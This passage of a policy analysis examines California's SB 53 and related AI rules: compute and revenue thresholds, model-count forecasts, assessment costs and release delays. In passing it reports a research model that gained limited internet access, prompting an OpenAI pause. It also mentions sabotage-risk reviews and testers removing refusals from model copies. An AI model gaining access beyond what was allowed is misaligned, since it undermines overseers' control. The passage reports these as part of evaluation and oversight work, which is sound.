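SB 53's definition of a developer makes no exception for foreign companies, so the law could cover a Chinese developer that offers a large model in California. However, it would be difficult to enforce the law against a company with no staff or assets in the United States. Neither American nor European regulators would apply their rules to models offered only in China.

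Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab each raised billions of dollars before they had much to sell. Opponents worry about companies like these, but the revenue test exempts both from the full duties even if they train at the frontier. The European threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations is lower and more likely to capture start-ups. Inflection AI was a young start-up when it trained Inflection-2 above that threshold in 2023.

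### Why published counts disagree

Estimates of how many developers or models a threshold covers range from none to several dozen, mainly because they count different things at different dates.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite Epoch's April 2025 estimate of two publicly available models above 10^26 and about 30 above 10^25. These figures count models, so a company that released three would be counted three times. A 2024 federal proposal for reporting rules put the number of companies covered at zero to 15. The low end was reasonable at the time, because Epoch's database had no model above 10^26 until 2025, but the proposal also covered owners of very large computing clusters. Ball and Ramakrishnan's "five to ten firms" refers to American developers of frontier systems in mid-2025, regardless of their exact compute. The 5 to 15 providers that the EU drafters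 had in mind could be based anywhere and only had to exceed 10^25.

The table lists five American companies that are almost certainly covered and two more that may be, which is consistent with the range of five to ten.

### How the numbers grow

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They started with the total computing power available for AI and assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of 3.4, from a detailed analysis of chip supply, and 6.3, from the recent growth of training compute. They gave the first figure three times the weight of the second, a choice they call subjective.

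They then assumed that developers would use 40 per cent of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. To divide this among models of different sizes, they relied on a pattern in data from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took about 90 per cent of all training compute and those in the next factor of ten took about 9 per cent. They ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying the uncertain quantities. The table shows the median and, in brackets, the range that held 90 per cent of the runs.

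| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | Total above 10^27 by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

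A fixed compute threshold captures more models each year because the largest training runs keep growing, which widens the range of models between the threshold and the frontier. Our World in Data gives a long-run growth rate of 4.3-fold a year for notable models. If the largest runs grow at that rate, a threshold set at the frontier will be a tenth of the frontier after 19 months and a hundredth after a little over three years. In the median forecast, 22 new models pass 10^25 FLOP in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the following years.

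A relative threshold moves with the frontier, so the number of models it captures stays level. Suppose the largest run uses a share *s* of the year's training compute. Models within a factor of ten of it together use 90 per cent of the year's compute, and under the forecast's assumptions they average about 39 per cent of the largest run's compute. Their number is therefore about 0.9 ÷ (0.39 × *s*), or 2.3 ÷ *s*. The forecast's middle value for *s* is 16 per cent, which gives between 14 and 15 models. Total compute does not appear in the formula, so the count can stay the same while total compute grows a hundredfold. The count rises only if more developers share the frontier, which makes *s* smaller.

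The model's 90 per cent ranges contained the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a fairly weak test because several of its settings came from the same years. Later evidence mildly supports its forecasts. The highest public estimate in December 2026 was just short of 10^27, which fits the forecast of zero to five models above that level. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, though it used the same database. Both forecasts probably miss some models, since the database includes only notable ones.

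The forecast also counts models, not the companies that would bear any burden. Most of the 81 models forecast to exceed 10^26 in 2028 could come from a dozen developers, each releasing several a year. Under SB 53, cheaper computing would first add companies to the light tier. The full tier would grow only as more of them passed $500 million in revenue, a figure the law does not adjust for inflation. Andreessen Horowitz's argument that a fixed threshold will eventually reach small companies is therefore much stronger against the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower and has no revenue test.

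Under a relative threshold, a developer cannot tell whether it is covered without knowing the size of its rivals' largest training runs, which they often keep secret. Kumar and Manning describe one solution, in which a regulator sets the threshold every three months using the largest model then known. A harder problem is that a model able to help with a biological weapon would no longer be covered once rivals had built models ten times larger, although it would be no less dangerous. A relative threshold makes much more sense if the main worry is what the newest models might do than if the danger begins at some fixed level of capability.

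Legislators can also directly set the number of companies a law covers. SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would target the five fastest-moving laboratories, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

### Fine-tuning someone else's model

If a start-up downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and uses another 10^23 to adapt it for medicine, does the start-up become a frontier developer?

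SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer seem to conflict. The first adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning, which puts the adapted model well above the threshold. But the second refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". The start-up has used only a thousandth of 10^26, so the better reading is that it isn't covered. On that reading, the rule about adding up compute is meant to stop a developer from splitting its own training into stages that each fall below the threshold. No court has settled the point, and a cautious start-up might pay a lawyer to look at it.

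A frontier-size threshold could miss companies that heavily modify existing models. A company could put a strong open model through a large programme of reinforcement learning and make it far more capable, using less than 10^26 operations of its own. SB 1047 addressed this by covering fine-tuning above 3 × 10^25 operations. Another proposal would count the modifier as a developer once its own compute exceeded 15 per cent of the original model's. The European Commission's guidelines set that share at one third.

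For the start-up's base model, 15 per cent also comes to 3 × 10^25 operations, or about $42 million at the illustrative price, which few companies would spend by accident. Ball and Ramakrishnan report industry estimates that leading developers put 10 to 20 per cent of their training compute into the stages after initial training, so a 15 per cent rule would catch a company that repeated that work on a large scale and leave out ordinary customisation. The rule stops being useful for the very largest models. For a model the size of GPT-6 Astra, 15 per cent is 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so a company would pass California's existing line before it reached the fine-tuning limit.

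### Distillation and small capable models

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. SB 53 counts the compute used to train and later modify the smaller model, but does not mention the compute used to train the larger one. The law will therefore usually not cover a distilled model, even when it covers the larger model.

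This creates a gap at companies that are otherwise fully covered. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months, and probably stayed below 10^26 operations. The July draft of SB 53 would have required a company releasing such a model to publish a summary of its catastrophic risks, but the final version does not.

In SB 53, the legislature found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Newsom had made a similar complaint about SB 1047. But the size threshold makes SB 53 less burdensome than a law based on dangerous capability would be, because such a law would require many more developers to test their models just to find out whether it applied to them.

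### Affiliates

Without a rule on affiliates, a large company could avoid the full duties by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no revenue. SB 53 therefore counts the developer's revenue together with that of every person or company that controls it, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it.

xAI shows how far this reaches. It has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, so revenue from rockets and satellite internet counts towards the $500 million. The merger probably made no difference, because Elon Musk already controlled both companies and common control is enough.

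Minority investment is less clear, because SB 53 doesn't define control. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, but all five companies pass the revenue line anyway. The question matters more for a start-up with $40 million in revenue that sells 30 per cent of its shares and a board seat to a cloud company. If that counted as control, the start-up would move from the light tier to the full one even though its own revenue hadn't changed. The deal that pays for its computing could therefore bring new duties, although the start-up would also have a rich partner to help with them.

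### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these puzzles by deciding coverage company by company. They prefer a threshold based on a developer's total yearly spending on AI research or computing. A company above the threshold would have duties covering all its work, including small models, internal use and the protection of research secrets. US financial and insurance regulators already regulate by company, because the products they oversee change too quickly for rules about each one.

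Regulating companies rather than individual models handles distillation and long reasoning well, because the rules apply however a covered company made its model capable. Developers also wouldn't have to calculate the compute of every run or decide whether to keep the next one just under the limit. The main weakness is that the rules would miss small companies with dangerous models, such as a team that cheaply modified a powerful open model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept some role for rules about models and uses, but they want companies to be the main target.

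California's proposed *ASSURE Act* (2026), or AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December, would define a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The bill would also keep a compute test but lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The spending test matters more because the compute threshold would also fall. At 10^26, the test would exclude almost nobody, because a single run costs roughly $140 million at the same illustrative price. At 10^25, a run costs roughly $14 million, so a company could pass the compute threshold and still spend less than $100 million a year on frontier research. The companies most affected would be start-ups with a lot of capital and few customers. If Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines Lab trained a model above 10^25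 and spent more than $100 million a year on that research, it would have the full duties however little it earned. SB 53 exempts such companies from nearly everything, so under AB 1 start-ups as well as the largest developers would have to consider the cost of an assessment.

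## How much does a catastrophic-risk assessment cost a large developer?

The closest thing to an official cost estimate comes from a proposed federal rule that never took effect. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies that train the largest AI models to report to it every quarter. In its Federal Register notice (2024), the department estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total and affect "between zero and 15 companies". Critics of the rule divided 5,000 by 15 to get 333 hours a year per company. The department did not publish that figure, but it is now the usual starting point.

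The rule would have covered any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (the threshold California later chose) and any owner of a very large computing cluster. Each quarter, a company would have emailed the department a list of the training runs it planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions about the training, the company's defences against theft and sabotage, and the results of any red-team tests for dangers such as biological weapons or self-replication. The company would have had 30 days to reply, and seven days to answer any follow-up questions.

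These duties resemble SB 53's reporting requirements. They required a company only to hand over the results of tests it had already run. The 5,000-hour estimate therefore covers only paperwork and leaves out most of the cost of an assessment.

The 333-hour average is uncertain even as an estimate of paperwork alone. It comes from dividing 5,000 hours among 15 companies, the top of the department's range. With five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours. It also combines developers with cluster owners, who would have had less to describe. The department did not explain how it arrived at the 5,000-hour total or convert it into dollars.

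A total of 333 hours a year comes to 83 hours per quarterly report, or about two weeks of one person's time. That seems low for a document that lawyers, security engineers and researchers would want to check before it went to the government. CCIA, a trade association for computer and internet companies, told the department that the figure "vastly underestimates" the work. It cited industry experience but offered no number of its own, and used the point to argue for one or two reports a year instead of four.

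Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, notes that the US Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, another trade group, made the same objection. The only dollar figure he quotes from a critic, $570,000 to $815,500 a year, came from the head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, a business very different from training frontier models.

Official paperwork estimates have a poor record, with errors in both directions. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined 200 such estimates. In 76 cases the agency had not converted its hours into dollars. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on individual analysts' judgement and seldom checked the results afterwards. The Commerce Department's figure could easily be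 wrong by a large factor, but the audit gives no reason to assume it is too low.

The department never tested its estimate. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and no final rule followed. The department may have some evidence in its files, because it sent developers a mandatory survey on the same subjects in January 2024. The notice does not include how long they took to answer it.

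### Asking chatbots for an estimate

Rinehart tried another method in March 2025, telling three chatbots to act as a covered company's compliance officer and estimate how many hours it would take to comply with the Commerce rule in its first year. ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140.

He concludes that official figures tend to be too low, but these three answers only weakly support that. One is below 333 hours, one is 14 per cent above it, and only Claude's is much higher. His case is stronger for California's privacy rules, where the state expected a risk assessment to take 120 hours in the first year and Claude and Grok both gave 400 hours or more.

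A chatbot asked to play a compliance officer has no records of hours worked on which to base an estimate. Its answer depends on the wording of the prompt and on what its training data contained about other regulations. The three chatbots' estimates differed by a factor of four, which suggests that none was based on much evidence. Rinehart himself calls all the estimates "heroic" and treats the chatbots' answers as a rough check. Claude's 1,140 hours is still useful as a deliberately high figure for paperwork, to test whether the conclusion changes.

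### What the hours leave out

The expensive part of an assessment is finding out what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, describes how developers do this for biological weapons. Developers work with biologists to write questions, then compare the model's long answers with those of experts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic also ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate steps in acquiring a pathogen, and measured its accuracy on a public benchmark of laboratory knowledge.

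Question sets are expensive to write but cheap to rerun on each new model, until models answer nearly every question correctly and the developer has to commission harder ones. An uplift trial needs volunteers, supervisors, graders and sometimes a laboratory, and its result goes out of date when a better model appears. Red-teaming takes the time of specialists who could earn well elsewhere.

Computing costs depend on how thoroughly testers probe for dangerous abilities. A model may do badly on a dangerous task because it refuses or because it lacks the right tools, so serious testers try to get around both obstacles. They may train a copy of the model further to stop it refusing, then run it many times on long tasks. Outside evaluators repeat some of this work and charge their own fees.

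Developers publish many of the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments but seldom disclose what the assessments cost. The most detailed recent account of a frontier developer's finances is Anthropic's filing for its 2026 stock-market listing. Reports on the filing give total spending on computing and roughly how it was split between research and serving customers, but no separate figure for safety testing. The legislature's fiscal analyses of bills like SB 53 estimate costs to the state government, not to companies.

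A cost estimate therefore has to rely on assumptions about staff and prices. The assumptions below are for a developer that releases four frontier models a year and tests all of them thoroughly. None of these assumptions comes from a company's accounts.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff | 50 people at $1 million each, including shares and overheads | $50 million |
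| Expert red-teaming | 40 specialists for 200 hours per model, at $250 an hour | $8 million |
| Human uplift trials | Two trials at $3 million each | $6 million |
| Computing | 2 million chip-hours per model, at $2 an hour | $16 million |
| Outside evaluators | Five contracts at $2 million each | $10 million |
| Total | | $90 million |

The $3 million for a trial allows $750,000 to pay 150 participants $50 an hour for 100 hours each, and $2.25 million for the laboratory, materials, supervision and grading. The computing is about 3 per cent of the 69 million chip-hours that a training run of 10^26 operations would take at the speeds assumed earlier. Staff is the largest and least certain item. The figure of 50 people is a guess, and doubling it would raise the total to $140 million.

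The programme leaves out the cost of safeguards, such as filters and monitors, and any revenue lost if testing delays a release.

### How much large developers spend on research

Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Only about a tenth of that paid for the final training runs of models OpenAI released, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Dividing a compliance cost by the price of one training run, as people sometimes do, would therefore make the burden look about ten times larger than dividing it by that year's spending on research computing.

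The $5 billion figure is now well out of date. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic alone spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. The company spent $8.945 billion on all computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

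If "most" means just over half, Anthropic was spending at least $4.5 billion on research computing every six months, or about $9 billion a year. That figure is cautious because spending has since risen. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half.

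You's growth rate for OpenAI's total computing is threefold a year. If research computing grew at that rate, the $5 billion of 2024 would become about $45 billion in 2026. But OpenAI may have shifted some computing from research to customers, so the worked example does not rely on that number.

### The worked example

The low paperwork case multiplies the 333 hours by an assumed $100 an hour, which gives $33,300 a year. The high case multiplies Claude's 1,140 hours by $395 an hour, which gives $450,300. Rinehart also supplied that rate, which he found on a website where contractors report their pay. It is what companies pay for contract software engineers who build web pages. He applied it to a California privacy rule, so combining it with the Commerce rule's hours is only a way to get a high number.

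| Case | Yearly cost | Share of $5 billion (OpenAI, 2024) | Share of $9 billion (Anthropic, 2026, cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low paperwork | $33,300 | 0.0007% | 0.0004% |
| High paperwork | $450,300 | 0.009% | 0.005% |
| Full testing programme | $90 million | 1.8% | 1.0% |

Paperwork is a trivial cost for a developer of this size under any plausible estimate. If the true burden is ten times the official one, as trade groups claim, 3,330 hours at $395 an hour would cost $1.3 million, or 0.03 per cent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. If top lawyers did all 1,140 hours of the high case at $2,000 an hour, the bill would be $2.3 million. To reach 1 per cent of OpenAI's research computing spending at the $395 rate, a developer would need about 127,000 hours, a full year's work for more than 60 people.

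The full testing programme, at 1 to 1.8 per cent, is not clearly trivial, but it is far below the 5 per cent that would force a developer to cut other work. Reaching 5 per cent of $9 billion would take $450 million a year.

These percentages are probably too high, because both research figures count only computing and omit researchers' salaries, which are large. In Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 expenses, staff and all other non-computing expenses total $2.9 billion. The $5 billion comparison also uses a research budget from 2024, when models could do less and needed less testing, for a programme designed for 2026.

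The share could rise or fall as developers grow. Research budgets have been rising several-fold a year, and a team of 50 evaluators costs much the same whether the company spends $5 billion or $50 billion. But tests also get more expensive as models improve. An evaluator could once judge a model by its answers to a few hundred questions, but testing an agent that works on a task for days takes far more computing and skilled labor.

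The cost as a share of research computing spending depends heavily on the developer's size. MiniMax, a Chinese company that listed its shares in January 2026, spent $141 million on research computing in a year, according to Denain and Wu. The high paperwork case would be 0.3 per cent of that, but the full programme would be 64 per cent. MiniMax earned far too little in 2025 to face SB 53's full duties, and it would not be sensible for a company of its size to run a $90 million testing programme. But the comparison shows that the relative cost stays small largely because the revenue threshold exempts smaller developers from the full duties.

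### What the laws add to existing practice

Legal requirements account for only part of the $90 million total, because the largest developers were doing much of this work before any law required it.

METR counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. The first framework appeared in September 2023. The twelve companies include all five that SB 53 almost certainly covers, plus Microsoft and Amazon, which it may cover. The frameworks of all seven set capability thresholds and describe deployment safeguards, two central elements of what SB 53 requires frameworks to address. For these companies, the duty to publish a framework mostly means editing an existing document and having lawyers review it more carefully.

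Some of the twelve companies are much smaller, including Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, and Cohere, which sells models to businesses. Both published frameworks though no law required it. Writing one evidently does not strain a young company's budget, although a short policy written for public relations costs less than one that a regulator can enforce.

METR found less agreement about the testing itself. Nine of the twelve frameworks specify when or how often the company will run evaluations, and seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities. xAI's does neither. Since xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU Code, which calls for state-of-the-art evaluations, it may have had to add testing where Anthropic or Google DeepMind mainly had to document what they already did.

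A 2025 study by Lily Stelling and colleagues compared a late draft of the EU Code with public documents from more than a dozen AI companies. For most of the safety measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. CSET could still be right that the Code goes far beyond current practice. The passages show that the measures have precedents, but not that the companies follow them for every model or to the standard the Code demands, and several other companies may not have adopted them at all.

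The assumed programme gives a rough range of costs for a law that requires all of it. A developer that already runs the whole programme would pay only for the extra paperwork, between $33,300 and $450,300. One that runs two thirds of it would pay $30 million to add the rest, or 0.3 per cent of $9 billion. A developer that had done no testing would pay the full $90 million.

The state laws' requirements are less specific. Under SB 53, a developer with no testing team could write a modest framework and comply with it for much less, so the added cost in California for the largest developers is probably close to the paperwork figure. In Europe, the added cost is higher and varies more between companies.

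Anthropic (2026) reports on its transparency hub that the voluntary frameworks it has joined overlap considerably in their core requirements. A company that has tested a model for one framework can reuse most of the results for another, though differences between legal regimes add some cost.

### Whether voluntary testing would last

A company can abandon a voluntary practice when money is short or a rival pulls ahead, but a law takes away that option. The law's incremental cost is therefore arguably larger than a comparison with current practice suggests, because that comparison assumes companies would have continued the practice without the law.

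Some companies drop or weaken their promises. According to METR, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, only twelve of the twenty had published one.

Even committed companies revise their promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five new versions between February and July 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critic's blog post, points out that the 2023 original committed the company to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. The February version replaced that commitment with published goals on which Anthropic grades itself. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was meant to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. A company could not have rewritten a statutory duty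 to pause in the same way.

SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic made the change, but the act does not require a developer to promise a pause. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the act's requirements, so it can change its voluntary policy without changing that framework. SB 53 also lets a large developer make material changes to its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer must still have a framework and follow it, but it can lower the standards the framework sets.

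Losing the option to cut testing therefore costs a developer less in California than the argument implies. It matters more under the EU Code, where a signatory cannot choose weaker tests at will. Suppose a developer with the $90 million programme would have a one-in-four chance of halving it next year if no rule prevented this. Such a rule would cost the developer $45 million if it wanted to make the cut and nothing otherwise, or about $11 million on average. That is roughly 0.1 per cent of $9 billion, and the full $45 million is 0.5 per cent.

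Companies also decline to take some precautions alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept evaluators embedded in its offices on its own initiative, but will adopt its other proposals for "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does. A law requiring those other measures would add costs beyond those of current practice, but none of the four sets of rules now in place requires them.

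### Two figures that measure other laws

In a January 2026 commentary for Fortune, James Richardson and Eric Tanenblatt, who advise on regulatory risk at the law firm Dentons, used two much-quoted figures that suggest a different scale of cost. They wrote that compliance adds about 17 per cent to the cost of an AI system, and that California's privacy and cybersecurity rules cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year.

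The commentary attributes the 17 per cent to unnamed "industry estimates". The figure most likely comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission on the cost of the proposed AI Act. That study covered the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Its 17 per cent applied to a company that met none of the requirements beforehand, so it was closer to a maximum than an average. The proposal did not yet contain the duties for general-purpose models, which include catastrophic-risk assessment.

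Richardson and Tanenblatt attribute the $16,000 to regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which governs how businesses handle personal information. The figure probably comes from the state's assessment of those regulations, although their commentary does not cite it. Rinehart reports that the assessment covered 52,326 businesses and that its separate items add up to continuing costs of between $464 million and $927 million a year. That averages $8,900 to $17,700 per business, a range that includes $16,000. Cybersecurity audits were by far the largest item. The regulations do require a "risk assessment", which may explain some of the confusion, but it concerns risks to consumers' privacy.

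The commentary's most dramatic example is PerceptIn, a self-driving start-up that budgeted $10,000 for compliance and ended up paying more than $344,000 for each deployment, over twice its research costs. This example has the same problem, since PerceptIn was not a frontier developer and companies that put driverless vehicles on the road must satisfy rules unrelated to SB 53.

Applying such numbers to frontier developers can overstate or understate the cost. Seventeen per cent of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing would be $850 million, more than nine times the cost of the full testing programme above. The $16,000 figure is less than half the cost of the cheapest paperwork case.

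## Do the assessments delay the release of new models?

A large developer can afford to test its models, but if testing delays a release, it can't recover the time lost to rivals by spending more. There is no well-documented case of SB 53 delaying a release, and the best-known delays and restrictions of 2026 had other causes. The EU Code could cause longer delays than the state laws, because its signatories must finish a full assessment before launch.

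### When an assessment adds days

Suppose a developer finishes training a model and needs 21 more days to set up servers, test the product and brief customers. A risk assessment done alongside this work delays the launch only if it takes longer than 21 days, so one that ends on day 28 delays it by seven days. The law may cause only some of that delay. If the developer would have kept testing until day 25 anyway, the legal requirement adds three days, and the other four come from testing it would have done voluntarily.

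Developers can start much of the work before training ends, by writing test questions, hiring specialists and practising on earlier versions of the model. But the last stages of training change how a model behaves, so developers have to repeat some tests on the final version. Uplift trials are especially hard to schedule because volunteers may need weeks with the model.

The delay also depends on what the tests find. Most assessments might add no time, while one bad result leads to weeks of repairs and retesting. That delay is due more to a duty to reduce the risk, or to the developer's own standards, than to the duty to assess it.

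### What the rules require before launch

SB 53 has no waiting period, but a large developer must have the results of its risk assessments by launch day, because its release report has to summarise them. Under the text in AGORA, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so outside evaluators can start work before the report is due.

A developer must produce a new report for a "substantially modified" model. The developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a change counts as substantial, so a company that updates its models every few weeks has some control over how often it has to report.

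The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls at least 20 business days, or four weeks, appropriate for designing, running, debugging and analysing tests for most risks and test methods. Developers can start this work before training ends, and teams can study different risks at the same time. But a developer that left everything until the model was finished could face about a month's delay, which is long enough to matter in this market.

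The Code also lets signatories save time in several ways. They run lighter tests during development, at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training compute. They don't have to repeat parts of earlier assessments that still apply. They can skip the outside evaluation for a model that is no more capable or risky than one they have already assessed. The full Model Report can sometimes come after launch, so writing it need not delay the release.

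A developer that deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its earlier safety case must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. For companies that improve their models continually, these repeat assessments could be a bigger problem than the one before the first launch.

### How long testing takes in practice

Testing times vary widely. OpenAI spent six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with months previously. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

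The Financial Times report supports the opponents' case, because if competition had already cut testing to a few days, a rule that calls for four weeks could delay releases by weeks. Developers that already test thoroughly would face less delay than those that have cut back.

Outside evaluation doesn't have to stop a company from releasing models in quick succession. METR (2025) tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before OpenAI released it in November 2025, one week after releasing GPT-5.1. This example doesn't show how thorough an evaluation can be on that schedule.

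More detailed reviews often come after launch:

- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covers Opus 4 and 4.1, is dated 28 October, five months later.
- Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 and dated its report on the model's sabotage risk 11 February. METR (2026) published its review of that report on 12 March.
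- Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date.

In the last review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Reviewing a model after its release avoids delay, but the findings arrive too late to affect the launch. A law that required such a review before release could delay a model by months, but none of the four sets of rules requires one.

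Developers can also skip voluntary testing. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

### Releases before and after SB 53

If SB 53 had seriously slowed the largest developers, they might have released fewer models in 2026 than in 2025. The table lists major releases by two covered developers, based on company announcements and outside reports. The 2026 lists are incomplete, so their totals are minimums.

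| Developer | 2025 | 2026, to early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Opus 4 (May), Opus 4.1 (August), Sonnet 4.5 (September), Opus 4.5 (November) | Opus 4.6 (February), Mythos (April, restricted), Fable (by June), Opus 5.5 (by November), Fable 5.2 (November) |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (February), o3 (April), GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.1 (November), GPT-5.2 (December) | GPT-5.3-Codex (February), GPT-5.6 (limited release planned in June), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra (by November) |

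There is no sign of a large slowdown. But with about five releases a year, one model more or less changes the total by 20 per cent, so a slowdown of 5 per cent would not show up in the count. The count also depends on what companies choose to call a new model and how they divide improvements between releases.

A more basic problem is that a constant delay hardly affects the number of releases per year. If every assessment held up a launch by ten days, customers would wait ten days longer for each model, but the time between releases would stay the same.

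METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of work with access to internal data, measures Anthropic's speed of development by capability instead of by number of releases. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered a range of 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

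The main evidence was Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

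METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it from continuing over the next year. Legal duties that seriously held up research would be such a bottleneck, but METR was studying the effect of AI assistance, not regulation.

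These results make it hard to argue that SB 53 nearly stopped progress at Anthropic. They can't show that the law had no effect, because there is no 2026 without the law to compare against. Without it, Anthropic might have improved its models 2.1 times as fast instead of twice as fast, and METR's range is too wide to reveal the difference. The faster period also began in October 2025, three months before the law took effect. And METR measured how quickly models improved inside the company, including unreleased ones, so a delay between finishing a model and selling it might not appear in the results.

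### Delays that companies chose or governments requested

Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the model's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. No state had ordered the restriction, although SB 53 would have required Anthropic to follow any such limit in its own published framework.

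The federal government responded with voluntary testing, informal requests and one binding order. The White House considered reviewing the most capable models before release, but in the executive order of 2 June it only invited companies to give the government early access. The federal testing centre also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

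*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in early August that officials had finished the testing framework on schedule. Outsiders cannot easily judge how many days the tests add. The White House had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The administration later refused to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

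The word "voluntary" may also understate the pressure on companies. In June the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". That resembles an approval regime, but it came from conversations with two White House offices, not from an assessment law. By November, staff at the testing centre were also informally reporting to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

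OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 had other causes. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access, as OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This self-imposed pause lasted about eleven days, longer than many of the delays that opponents fear from an assessment.

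These cases make the effect of SB 53 harder to measure, because several new reasons for delay arose at once in 2026. If GPT-5.6 reached most customers late, a simple comparison of launch dates would wrongly attribute the delay from the federal request to California's law.

### Late launches in Europe

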